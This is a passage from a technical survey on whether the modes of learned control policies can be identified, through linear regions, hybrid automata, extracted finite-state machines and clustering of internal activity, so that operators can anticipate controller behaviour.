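where 1ᵣ(*o*) equals 1 if *o* lies in region *r* and 0 otherwise, so only one term counts at a time. To find *W*ᵣ, the analyst sets to zero every weight that leads out of a unit that is off in region *r*, then multiplies the layers' weight matrices together. A ReLU policy is therefore literally a switched controller, with one linear law per region.

Coupling this policy to a physical system gives a hybrid automaton. As Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, define it, such a model has a finite set of modes, a differential equation for the motion in each mode, conditions that hold while the system stays in a mode, conditions for switching (called guards), and rules that may reset some variables at a switch. Each region of the policy becomes a mode. If the physical system moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*) and the policy observes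 the full state *x*, the motion in region *r* is

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *W*ᵣ*x* + *b*ᵣ)

The guards are the borders of the region, and no resets are needed. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) covers the case where the physical system is also piecewise linear. In that case, each mode pairs one piece of the physical system with one region of the network.

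### A steering controller with three laws

Suppose a car is *e* metres to the right of its lane's centre, and a controller sets its sideways speed *u* in metres per second, with negative values to the left:

`u(e) = -0.2e - 0.6 max(0, e-1) + 0.6 max(0, -e-1)`

The last two terms are ReLUs. Two more ReLUs can produce the first term, since −0.2*e* equals −0.2 max(0, *e*) + 0.2 max(0, −*e*). The network then has four units.

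| Position of the car | Units that are on | Control law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 m to the left | max(0, −e) and max(0, −e−1) | u = −0.8e − 0.6 |
| Up to 1 m to the left | max(0, −e) | u = −0.2e |
| Up to 1 m to the right | max(0, e) | u = −0.2e |
| More than 1 m to the right | max(0, e) and max(0, e−1) | u = −0.8e + 0.6 |

The four activation patterns give only three control laws, because the two middle patterns have the same formula. A car that starts 2 metres to the right follows *e*(*t*) = 0.75 + 1.25 exp(−0.8*t*) and reaches the 1-metre border after about two seconds. The gentler law then applies, and the remaining distance halves every three and a half seconds.

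At the border, both laws give *u* = −0.2, so the car's sideways speed doesn't jump. Only the slope changes. Each further metre adds 0.8 to the correcting speed outside the border and 0.2 inside it. The output of every ReLU network is continuous because a unit's output is zero at the point where it switches. In the MD-88, by contrast, the switch from ALT CAP back to VERT SPD replaced a level-off with an unlimited climb.

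An engineer could have deliberately written the same steering rule, which corrects gently near the centre and firmly beyond a metre. In this approach, called gain scheduling, engineers choose a quantity such as airspeed, divide its range into a few bands, and tune a simple controller for each. Cohan and colleagues point out the similarity to ReLU policies. But in gain scheduling an engineer picks each border for a reason and can explain it to an operator, whereas in a trained policy the borders fall wherever the final weights put them. The formula for *u* doesn't show whether an engineer or training produced it. Whether regions can serve as modes depends on how many a trained policy has and whether their borders mean anything.

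### Counting regions in trained policies

A network with 192 ReLUs has 2¹⁹² conceivable activation patterns, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, but real networks produce far fewer. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives one reason: many units never switch within the states the analyst considers.

Cohan and colleagues made the first detailed study of regions in trained policies. They used networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 ReLUs in one to four layers, and four simulated locomotion tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They trained each size five times per task with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a different random seed each time. To count regions, they recorded the states along a run, joined successive states with straight lines, and calculated every point on those lines where a unit switched on or off. They did this one layer at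 a time, because a switch in an early layer changes the inputs to later ones. The counts include regions that a line crosses only between time steps, where the policy never chooses an action.

They expected training to pack more regions into the parts of the state space that the policy visits often, since smaller regions allow finer control, but the effect was modest. Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, border crossings rose by about 50% during training. Paths produced by random actions had about as many crossings per unit of distance as the finished policy's own path. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units and slightly higher in deeper networks. The count therefore reflects the size of the network more than the demands of the task, which would be unexpected if the regions were distinct ways of behaving.

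For HalfCheetah, they also trained networks of the same shapes to imitate the finished policies, choosing settings that gave a similar average score. The imitators crossed far fewer borders and did not show the general rise during training. They also started from a different kind of random weights, so the training method may not be the cause of these differences. Whatever the cause, policies that earn similar scores at the same task can have very different numbers of regions.

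More recent programs can list every region within a bounded set of inputs. The largest counts for controllers are in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), which uses the regions to prove stability.

| Network | Inputs | Units | Regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander policy | 8 | 128 | 734 |
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 39,835 |
| TaxiNet, for runway taxiing | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 |
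| Rejoin policy | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the sets of inputs differ. But the Rejoin policy has four times as many units as the LunarLander policy and nearly 8,700 times as many regions, so an analyst can't guess the count from the size of the network alone. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, knew of no method that estimates the number accurately without listing the regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no fast general method for exact counting exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

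### Verisig's modes come from the encoding

Many networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so they have no linear regions. Verisig still turns such a network into a hybrid automaton. Ivanov, Weimer and their co-authors wanted to use existing verification programs for hybrid automata, so they looked for a way to express the network's arithmetic as change over time.

Their units compute the sigmoid σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They introduce an artificial time *t* and define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tx*). This function starts at *g*(0) = 0.5 and obeys the differential equation

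d*g*/d*t* = *x g* (1 − *g*)

At *t* = 1, *g* has reached σ(*x*), the unit's correct output. For *x* = 2, for example, *g* moves from 0.5 to about 0.88. All the units in a layer can run at once, so one mode of the automaton computes one layer. When *t* reaches 1, the automaton switches to the next mode, resets *t* to zero and each *g* to 0.5, and loads the weighted sums for the next layer. A network of *L* layers gives *L* + 1 modes, including a starting mode that loads the inputs.

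The automaton passes through these modes in the same order every time the controller computes an action. The current mode shows how far the calculation has got, and it would be the same whether the car was turning left or right. One case study used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must first back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. The trained network pushed the car hard to the left from the leftmost starting positions and gently from the others. This difference was large enough that Ivanov and colleagues had to verify the starting positions in small groups, but the network's modes were the same for all of them.

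With this encoding, the researchers proved that the car would reach the goal with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The one group of starting positions that failed led them to a start at −0.6 that scored only 88. But such questions can be answered without giving the network modes. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, does this by passing polynomials with error bounds through the network instead of converting it into a hybrid automaton. The physical system keeps its own modes in both versions. For example, the car's motion changes when it hits the left-hand limit of the track.

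### Applying the four tests

Linear regions do best on accuracy because the piecewise-linear formula is an exact rewriting of the network. This exactness makes them useful for proofs. Vincent and Schwager, for example, used them to compute sets of starting states from which a simulated aircraft settles onto the runway's centreline.

The regions are usually too numerous for people to use, but programs can sometimes handle them. Vincent and Schwager's combined model of the taxiing aircraft and its controller has about 100,000 regions, roughly the number of states in the Rolland search. No pilot could remember even the 734 regions of the LunarLander policy. To turn a list of regions into a state machine, someone still has to work out which regions can follow each one, because two states in the same region can leave it across different borders.

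Listing the regions of one network twice gives the same answer, but networks that behave almost identically can have different regions. Adding two units to the steering network whose outputs always cancel, such as 0.1 max(0, *e*−0.5) and −0.1 max(0, *e*−0.5), creates a new border at half a metre and leaves every command unchanged. Replacing each max(0, *z*) with ln(1 + exp(100*z*))/100 rounds off the corners, which removes all the regions but changes the steering command by less than 0.005. No driver could notice either change. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of modes depends only on behaviour, so under it all three controllers must have the same modes, and the activation patterns can't be those modes.

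Knowing a policy's region also does little to help an operator predict the outcome. If the policy is memoryless and the operator sees the same readings it does, the region adds no information. If the policy has memory or inputs the operator cannot see, the region might be informative, but the outcome still need not change at the region's borders. The steering controller has three regions, and the laws in all three bring the car back to the centre of the lane. The faulty controller *u* = 0.2*e* has only one region, but it drives the car off the road to the left or to the right, depending on which side of the centre the car starts.

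### Merging regions

Some of these problems come from counting patterns when the formulas are what matter. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature. Two depend on how the network is built, and the other four depend only on the function it computes. In the steering example, the strictest count gives five patterns, including one that occurs only at *e* = 0, where all four units are off. Ignoring that point leaves four, and merging neighbours with equal formulas leaves three. Merging also removes the border that the cancelling units created.

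Exact merging probably won't shorten the list much for a trained network, because switching one unit normally changes the formula at least slightly. The analyst has to merge similar formulas instead, but similarity within a tolerance doesn't sort formulas into separate classes. An alternative is to fit a new, simpler controller to the network. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) starts with a single linear law for the whole state space. It splits off a new cell wherever the law's error against the network grows too large, and merges neighbouring cells if no coefficient of their laws differs by more than a set amount.

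This produced short lists of cells, with 13 for a task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle, and 32 for Mountain Car. Over repeated fits, the simplified Mountain Car controllers averaged about 93.5, as did the original. On the task with the pit, the average fell from 16.6 to 12.7, and the 13-cell version failed to avoid the pit from several important positions. An operator who relied on those cells would be wrong about the policy where mistakes matter most. Deproost and colleagues also chose their thresholds ad hoc, and the scores of repeated fits don't show whether the borders fell in the same places each time.

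The 32 Mountain Car formulas, which they published in full, reveal a further problem. At the centres of their cells, 26 of the formulas give a push within 5% of full force. Ten of the 32 push left and 22 push right. Two nearby cells, for example, have the laws

−0.707*x* + 0.454*v* + 0.585 and −0.281*x* + 0.511*v* + 0.811

where *x* is the car's position and *v* its velocity. Both come to almost exactly 1, full force to the right, at the centres of their cells. Their coefficients are too different for the rule to merge them, although the car does the same thing in both. What an operator would want to know is roughly when the controller pushes left and when it pushes right, and comparing formulas doesn't produce that description.

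Larger groupings have other drawbacks. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), which concerns networks in general, questions whether activation patterns are useful for studying practical learning problems. It proposes grouping all inputs that turn on every unit along a given path through the network. For two layers of 64 units, this gives at most 4,096 groups, compared with 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns. But one input can turn on several paths, so the groups overlap, whereas a system is in one mode at a time.

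A designer can also avoid having to merge laws by limiting their number before training. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* does this with the HyperCombinator, a network that lets the designer keep the number of linear sub-policies small. This helps with new controllers but not with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

### Policies that choose from a list of actions

The network's output is continuous, but some controllers don't send it directly to the machine. Each ACAS Xu network, for instance, outputs five scores, one for each possible manoeuvre. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a separate step that turns these scores into a command. The command can jump even though the scores change continuously.

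Suppose a steering policy chooses between full left, straight ahead and full right. When the car is *e* metres to the right of the centre, the network gives these commands the scores *e*, 0.5 and −*e*, and the controller takes the highest. The car goes straight at *e* = 0.49 and steers full left at *e* = 0.51, but none of the scores changes slope between those points. If the network builds *e* from two ReLUs, the only border between its linear regions is at *e* = 0, and the command is "straight" on both sides of it. The jumps in steering that a driver would notice are therefore in different places from the border between linear regions.

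Grouping states by the chosen action fixes much of what is wrong with linear regions. For ACAS Xu, an operator would have five manoeuvres to remember instead of 39,835 regions, and the groups don't change if the network is rewritten to make the same choices. But an operator can usually see the current command and needs to know what will follow. A car at 0.51 metres may steer left for one time step and then go straight, while one at 2 metres keeps steering left for much longer. Both cars start with the same command, so predicting what comes next requires a record of how one state leads to another.

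## Finite-state machines extracted from learned policies

A state machine is a record of this kind, and computer scientists have extracted them from neural networks since the 1990s. The early networks read strings of symbols and decided whether each string belonged to a formal language. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extended this to policies with memory. They suspected that such a policy often uses its continuous memory *h* to store a few discrete facts, much as the MD-88's autopilot stores whether the capture is armed. If so, rounding *h* to a limited set of values should reveal those facts.

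### From memory to a table of states

Koul and colleagues' main examples were policies for Atari video games, each with a memory of 32 numbers. The extraction takes six steps.

1. Run the trained policy and record, at every step, its memory and the features it computes from the screen. In the Atari games, part of each run included random actions, so that the recordings would cover unusual situations.
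2. Train an autoencoder on the recorded memories. This is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Each unit in the narrow layer can output only −1, 0 or 1, so every memory gets a discrete code. A second autoencoder does the same for the screen features.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that its memory and observations pass through the codes at every step. If the imperfect rebuilding harms performance, retrain the network to match the original's action probabilities.
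4. Run this quantised network and tabulate what happens. The table has a row for each memory code and a column for each observation code, and each cell gives the next memory code. The memory code alone determines the action, which makes this a Moore machine, a state machine whose output depends only on its state.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states. Koul and colleagues used an algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959.
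6. Let the minimised machine play the game, and compare its score with the original's.

They first tried the method on tasks with known answers. In their Mode Counter tasks, the environment moves through four hidden modes, and the policy must choose the action that belongs to the current one. The policy needs memory, observations or both, depending on the version of the task. Eleven of twelve extractions produced the smallest machine that solves the task. The twelfth had 50 states where 10 would have been enough, and it scored 98%.

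For the Atari games nobody knew the right machine. Koul and colleagues extracted four machines per game, using autoencoders of different sizes.

| Game | Original's score | States before minimising | States after | Machine's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3 or 4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26 or 49 | 24 or 33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13 or 14 | 97–100 |
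| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8 or 11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

Some of these machines are small enough to draw on a page, which makes it possible to see things about the policies that are hard to see by watching the games. In the three-state Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next state, so the policy doesn't need its memory. The Bowling machines have only one observation code, so they output a fixed sequence of button presses regardless of what is on the screen.

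The quantised networks scored much lower than the originals on Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The quantised network doesn't press it, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues traced the lower scores to poor reconstruction in rare but critical parts of the game like this one.

### Whether minimising merges too much

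In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that minimising a machine hides how the policy works. They show four Pong frames that all lead into one state of a minimal machine, although a person would say quite different things are happening in them. They instead keep the large machine and simplify only the drawing, for example by replacing an unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states from which the next step depends on the observation. One of their Bowling machines had 630 states but only five decision points.

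Under Bredereke and Lankenau's behavioural definition, two situations can correctly be merged if they have the same potential future behaviour, even if they look different. That definition concerns the behaviour of the whole system, but the minimising algorithm compares only the policy's button presses. For a policy that doesn't need its memory, the minimal machine has one state per action. The three states of the Pong machine are its three actions, so an operator who knows the state learns only the current command.

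The complaint is therefore justified, but the problem comes from the choice of labels, not from the merging. The algorithm never merges two states with different labels, and an analyst can choose labels other than button presses. If the labels are "will level off" and "will not level off", the algorithm keeps those two situations separate. The states must then include enough information about the aircraft to determine which label applies, because the controller's memory alone may not be enough.

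Blank cells in the table are a more serious problem. A recording fills a cell only if that observation occurred in that state, and Paull and Unger's algorithm may treat a blank in whatever way allows a merger. Suppose an analyst extracts a machine from recorded MD-88 climbs. In one state the aircraft is climbing with the capture armed, and it levels off when it gets near the set altitude. In another it is climbing with the capture unarmed, but every such climb in the recordings ended before the aircraft got near the set altitude. Both states have the label "climb", and pressing the capture button leads from each to the other. The recordings contain nothing that distinguishes the two states, so the algorithm can merge them into one that always levels off. The extracted machine would then contain the same mistake as the captain's mental model, and comparing the two would show no divergence.

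Blank cells may also explain why minimising Danesh and colleagues' machines lowered the score in Lunar Lander, where conditions vary, but not in their seven Atari games, which run the same way every time. In Lunar Lander, minimising reduced 1,426 states to 41, and the score fell from 180.4 to 165. With a larger observation autoencoder, it reduced 1,389 states to 19, and the score fell from 204.9 to 147. New landings can reach cells that were blank in the recordings, where the merged machine follows transitions that were never recorded.

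### Continuous thrust

Atari policies choose from a few buttons, but many controllers output continuous commands. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, adapted the method to a simulated underwater platform that has to stay near a fixed point. Disturbances push the platform with a peak force of 2.6 to 3 newtons in each direction, while its thrusters can produce only 2. The controller, called a DOB-net (for "disturbance observer"), needs memory because it has to infer the pattern of the disturbances from the platform's past movements.

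A Moore machine has a finite set of outputs, so Lu and Liu quantised the thrust too, using four three-level units that allow 81 commands. Inserting the autoencoders for thrust and observations made the controller 31% worse, and retraining reduced this to about 10%. With the memory quantised as well, the controller was about 12% worse.

In 400 runs of 200 steps, this controller passed through 16,931 memory codes and 15,619 observation codes. A table with a cell for every pair of these codes has about 264 million cells, and the 80,000 recorded steps can fill at most one in 3,300 of them. After minimisation there were 114 states and 2,047 groups of observations, still too many to interpret.

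Lu and Liu then kept only the states that at least 17 of 20 runs had visited. Six remained, the starting state and five in which the thrust is at its limit in all three directions. In 14 of the 20 runs, the controller settled into a cycle among these states, in time with the disturbances. Engineers have designed similar switching by hand for thrusters that often reach their limits, and they call the discrete states in those designs modes. This is encouraging evidence that training can produce something like modes without anyone specifying them. But the six-state machine leaves out the continuous control between switches, as Lu and Liu acknowledge. Selecting the most visited states is also a poor fit for mode-confusion analysis, because surprises often come from rare states. For example, the MD-88 had been in ALT CAP for only a tenth of a second when the captain turned the wheel.

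### A state machine that does part of the steering

In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) use an extracted state machine as part of ENAP, a new controller for robot arms. They learn the state machine from recordings of human demonstrations or of an existing policy.

One network turns each camera image and arm position into a list of features. A clustering program groups the features into symbols and determines the number of groups automatically. A recurrent network then condenses the history of symbols and actions into a vector. To find the states, Pan and colleagues adapted L*, a classic algorithm that assigns two histories to the same state if they have identical futures. This is the same criterion as in the behavioural definition.

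L* normally checks whether two histories are alike by testing what the system does after any chosen sequence of inputs. Most of those sequences don't appear in the recordings, so ENAP treats two histories as alike if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The search begins with one recorded history and adds a state whenever a recording leads to a history unlike all those already in the machine. It then tests the machine against further recordings and adds states if the machine doesn't fit them.

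The result is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both the state and the current symbol. The output is the average of the actions recorded in that situation. A second network, called the residual network, adds a correction:

action = average action for this state and symbol + correction

The average gives a rough movement, which the correction makes precise. Pan and colleagues compared ENAP with several large models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They used about 400 recordings per task in simulation and about 25 on a real robot.

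| Task | ENAP's success rate | Comparison model's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 63.2% | 51.6% (π0) |
| Stacking two cubes in either order (simulated) | 76.0% | 73.4% (π0) |
| Stacking Lego bricks (real) | 88.2% | 58.8% (π0.5) |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | 96.8% | 90.6% (FLOWER) |
| Five steps that depend on earlier ones (simulated) | 28.2% | 15.9% (FLOWER) |

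The success rates on the real robot are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests about 17 trials per task. The Lego result is therefore less certain than the simulated ones, but ENAP also did better in the other two real-robot tasks.

ENAP's current state is a variable in the running controller, so a designer could show it on a display, as on the MD-88. But it would be a less dependable guide than `pitch_mode`. The control formula doesn't limit the correction, so the arm's movement can differ from what the state suggests. In the Lego task, one state leads to different branches depending on where the brick is, and the correction determines which branch the robot takes. A language model named the states, using labels such as "Hold", from representative images, and nothing guarantees that the robot's behaviour fits those names.

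The states also depend on how the analyst derives them. Three image encoders gave three different machines for the peg task, and the success rate changed with the threshold for treating histories as alike. Pan and colleagues accept this because they judge a machine by how well the robot performs. This is a weakness for divergence analysis, because a mode should stay the same when someone extracts it again.

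### Explaining a policy or replacing it

For the last two rows of the table, Pan and colleagues extracted the state machine from FLOWER's own internal features. On the task whose steps depend on earlier ones, the new controller succeeded in 28.2% of runs and FLOWER in 15.9%. If both faced the same starting conditions, at least 12% of the runs must have ended differently under the two controllers. The higher success rate is a good result for a replacement, but the difference in outcomes rules out using the new controller as an accurate description of FLOWER.

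A finite-state machine used to explain a policy has to reproduce the policy's faults as well as its successes. If FLOWER drops a block in certain situations, its operator needs a model that drops the block in those situations too. A machine that replaces the policy only has to do the job well. Once it is in control, it doesn't have to match the old policy, and an analyst can check it directly.

The way researchers retrain a quantised network affects which of these they get. Koul and colleagues trained theirs to match the original's action probabilities, which keeps it close to the policy they wanted to explain. Lu and Liu retrained their thrust and observation autoencoders by reinforcement learning, which rewards good control whether or not the original would have acted the same way. The cyclic switching they found therefore belongs to the retrained controller, and probably but not certainly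 to the original.

### Clustering until the transitions are deterministic

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted machines they could prove correct, though on a much simpler kind of task. Their controller occupies one cell of an unlimited grid. At each step it reads the symbol there, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. Repeating this lets it add and multiply numbers with the usual school methods. Papazov and colleagues trained the controllers on recordings of hand-written programs, without showing them the programs' internal states. One network learned a procedure from 25 recorded additions of binary numbers with at most three digits, and the procedure also worked on 5,000-digit numbers. One such sum takes 50,070,010 steps, and the network got every step right.

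To extract a state machine, a program records the network's memory over many runs and connects any two memories within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes a state. If a state and symbol lead to two groups, the program merges those groups. If a state needs two actions for one symbol, ε was too large, so the program halves it and starts again. It stops when every recorded combination of state and symbol has exactly one action and one successor.

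The program connects neighbours in chains, and the same reasoning would put every aircraft speed into one mode. Chaining is safer here because merging too much is likely to produce conflicting actions, and the program then goes back to a smaller ε. The program also leaves blank cells blank when it minimises the machine. It merges two states only if the recordings fill the same cells for both, so it would have kept the armed and unarmed MD-88 climbs apart.

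This caution leads to more states. The hand-written program for binary addition has 11 states and the extracted machine has 22. For binary multiplication, the hand-written program has 32 and the extracted machine has 61. Papazov and colleagues trained a different kind of network on the same tasks and converted it by another method, which gave 17 states for addition and 52 for multiplication. They proved that all of these machines take the same steps as the hand-written programs on every valid input of any length. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, generated the proofs, and they verified them. The addition machines with 11, 17 and 22 states therefore behave identically on valid inputs, so the number of extracted states is not the number of modes. Filling in blanks can give a smaller machine but risks inventing behaviour.

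The proofs apply to the extracted machines. To extend the proofs to the networks that yielded the 22- and 61-state machines, Papazov and colleagues must assume that no further run would change the extracted graph. They tested this assumption by adding runs one at a time. The graph for binary addition had stopped changing by the fourth of 100 runs, but the 182-state graph for decimal multiplication stopped changing only around the 1,870th of 2,000. They point out that this stability supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

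Even so, this is a useful check for any extraction. Danesh and colleagues saw the opposite in Atari games with added randomness, where different runs passed mostly through different states. They suggest that their quantising may be inadequate, or that the policy may consist of many memorised sequences. In the second case, there would be no short list of modes. A physical controller with noisy sensors is probably closer to these games than to arithmetic on a grid.

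### How closely a machine follows the policy

Fidelity is how often an extracted machine takes the same action as the original policy. If errors are independent, a machine with 99% fidelity per step matches the policy at every step in only about 5% of 300-step runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Matching it throughout 95% of these runs would require 99.983% fidelity, or about one error in 5,850 steps.

Errors are rarely independent, so the share of runs that agree throughout can be much higher or lower than independence would predict. An error rate of 1% means an average of three errors per 300-step run. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step, the other 99 agree completely. If every run goes wrong at the same three steps, perhaps as the aircraft changes from a climb to level flight, no run agrees throughout. The missing button press in Breakout is an error of the second kind, because it comes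 at the same point each time and ends the game. An analyst should therefore count the runs that agree throughout and note when errors occur, as well as averaging over steps.

Researchers more often report the task score. A large drop in score shows that a machine is unfaithful, as in Breakout, but an equal score is only weak evidence that it is faithful. Koul and colleagues' Bowling machines all scored 60, though some had 24 states and others 33. Each machine presses a fixed sequence of buttons, and the smallest machine that can produce a given sequence has a set number of states. If the minimisation was exact, the 24-state and 33-state machines must press different buttons at some point, so they can't all be faithful to the original.

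Danesh and colleagues deliberately changed their machines' behaviour by removing branches at each decision point, one at a time, and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They kept each change if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left machines whose actions don't depend on the screen. In Pong, the only decision had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The pruned Pong machine scores 21, as the original does, as long as the game never varies. If someone moved the ball, the fixed sequence of actions might miss it, while the original policy might still hit it.

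Perfect agreement on a large set of tests isn't enough either. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that matches the correct program at every step on all binary additions of up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer ones. They also proved that no general procedure can calculate, for every pair of controllers of this kind, how long the test inputs must get for testing to be enough.

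Extraction methods that aim only to match recorded runs have this limitation. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fits machines to a recurrent policy's decisions "on sampled training trajectories as closely as possible". The limitation is especially serious for mode confusion, because the operator's actions are among the events. Recordings of a policy flying undisturbed don't show a pilot turning a wheel just after the mode changes. To include such cases, an analyst has to insert the operator's possible actions into the simulated runs at many moments, including unlikely ones.

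With a quantised network, the analyst can also fill some blank cells by calculation. The next memory code depends only on the current memory code and the observation code, so the analyst can compute the result for any pair, even one that has not occurred. Some pairs will be physically impossible. As in Rushby's loose model of the autopilot, the extra sequences they add can cause false alarms but cannot hide a problem. The completed table describes the quantised network, so if the original network is still flying the aircraft, the analyst also has to show that the two networks agree in the newly filled cells, where there are no recordings to compare.

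## Clusters in a policy's internal activity and actions

Extracting a state machine usually means altering the policy or fitting a second model to it, but clustering leaves the policy unchanged. An analyst runs the trained network, records its internal activity at every step, and has a program group similar recordings. The activity at one moment, called the latent state, is a list of numbers, so the analyst can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the network has a few distinct ways of working, the points should form a few clusters, and each cluster is a candidate mode. Pan and colleagues used clusters to build a state machine, but other researchers treat the clusters themselves as modes.

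### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

Remman and Lekkas (2024) tried this on the two-hill Mountain Car task in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*. They changed the scoring so that each time step subtracts one point and reaching the goal adds 100, so a higher score always means a faster run. They trained one policy, ran it from 100 starting states spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities, and recorded the 64 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. The analysis then took four steps.

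1. Compress the data. Several of the 64 numbers were constant or closely followed the others, and 13 directions accounted for 99.9% of the variation. A program called PaCMAP therefore reduced each point to 13 numbers, while trying to keep near points near and distant points distant.
2. Cut each run's path through this space into line segments, at the places where the path changes abruptly.
3. Group segments that lie close together and point the same way, whichever runs they come from, and add each leftover segment to the nearest group.
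4. Plot the groups by the car's position and velocity, and describe by eye what the car does in each.

The program found 17 clusters without the compression and 42 with it. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 because several of the 17 mixed pushing left with pushing right. The two results partly agree, since many borders between the 17 clusters reappear among the 42. But the policy was the same both times, so neither number depends on the policy alone. Compression changes the distances between points, and therefore the clusters, without adding information about the network. Remman and Lekkas also chose PaCMAP's most influential setting by looking for the picture that separated the data most clearly, which favours visible gaps whether or not the policy has any.

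The count is even less settled in larger networks. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) studied GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They clustered 24,000 recorded moments from 24 tabletop tasks after preparing the data in four ways. One of these, weighting, emphasises the image and language features that most influence the part of the network that produces the actions.

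| Preparation | Mean number of clusters | Mean silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15,704 | 0.08 |
| Weighting | 3,835 | 0.14 |
| Compression | 26 | 0.13 |
| Weighting and compression | 7 | 0.16 |

A silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and is near 0 when clusters overlap, so even the best result here is weak. Compression reduced the number of clusters in GR00T but more than doubled it in Mountain Car.

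### What the forced actions show

The Mountain Car policy has no memory, so each cluster is just an area on a chart of the car's position and velocity. As with linear regions, a cluster's name adds nothing for an operator who has both readings. It could still be a handy summary, but it can mislead. For example, two of the runs that Remman and Lekkas discuss begin in the same cluster, which they describe as switching the direction of acceleration. One car goes straight up to the goal, while the other first goes back up the left-hand hill.

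Remman and Lekkas took such inconsistencies as signs that the policy was making mistakes, and tested this by overriding its first actions. In one run, the car started at position −0.35, moving right, and the policy pushed it further right before turning back. Forcing a single push to the left at the start raised the score from 17 to 22, meaning the car arrived five steps sooner. In another run, the car started at rest at −0.7, and forcing three full pushes to the right raised the score from 37 to 41, so the car arrived four steps sooner.

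This is good evidence that the policy acts poorly from those two starting states, but it isn't evidence that the clusters are modes of the network, because Remman and Lekkas changed the car's actions and never edited a latent state. Similar changes at places chosen without the clusters might have helped just as much, but they didn't test this. They acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found these weak spots by watching the car.

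### Phases of a stride

Clusters are easier to interpret when they match behaviour people already have names for, such as the phases of a stride. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for phases in a policy that controls the simulated HalfCheetah. They clustered the body's postures and velocities, not the network's activity, and chose the number of clusters between 2 and 20 that made the next cluster most predictable. This gave ten phases, including landing on the front leg, leaning back and rising into the air. Nine of the phases each have a most likely successor, which follows more than 70% of the time. From the tenth, in mid-air, the cheetah starts a new stride in 276 of 546 cases and passes through four extra phases first in 244.

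The ten phases are close to being consecutive time steps of a stride, although the result looks like a diagram of modes. The published transition counts show that the phase changes at about 95% of the 5,000 recorded steps, and most phases last a single step. Cutting any regular motion into consecutive pieces would give a similar ring. The branch could be more useful to an operator, because it separates short strides from longer ones that occur when the cheetah leaves the ground leaning too far back.

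### Agents that remember a smell

A policy with memory can have modes that the current readings don't reveal. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained simulated insects to find the source of an odour carried by a shifting wind. At each moment the network receives only the wind's two components and the local odour strength, and it has 64 memory units. The team trained 14 networks and analysed the best five.

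The researchers divided the agents' flight into three kinds of behaviour. A "tracking" agent meets the odour at least every half second and moves quickly towards the source. A "recovering" agent has recently lost the odour and makes large, irregular movements, usually across the wind. A "lost" agent has typically gone more than a second without odour, and flies in spirals or weaves from side to side. In four of the five networks, internal activity was funnel-shaped during tracking and ran in loops during lost flight, with a shapeless region between them for recovery.

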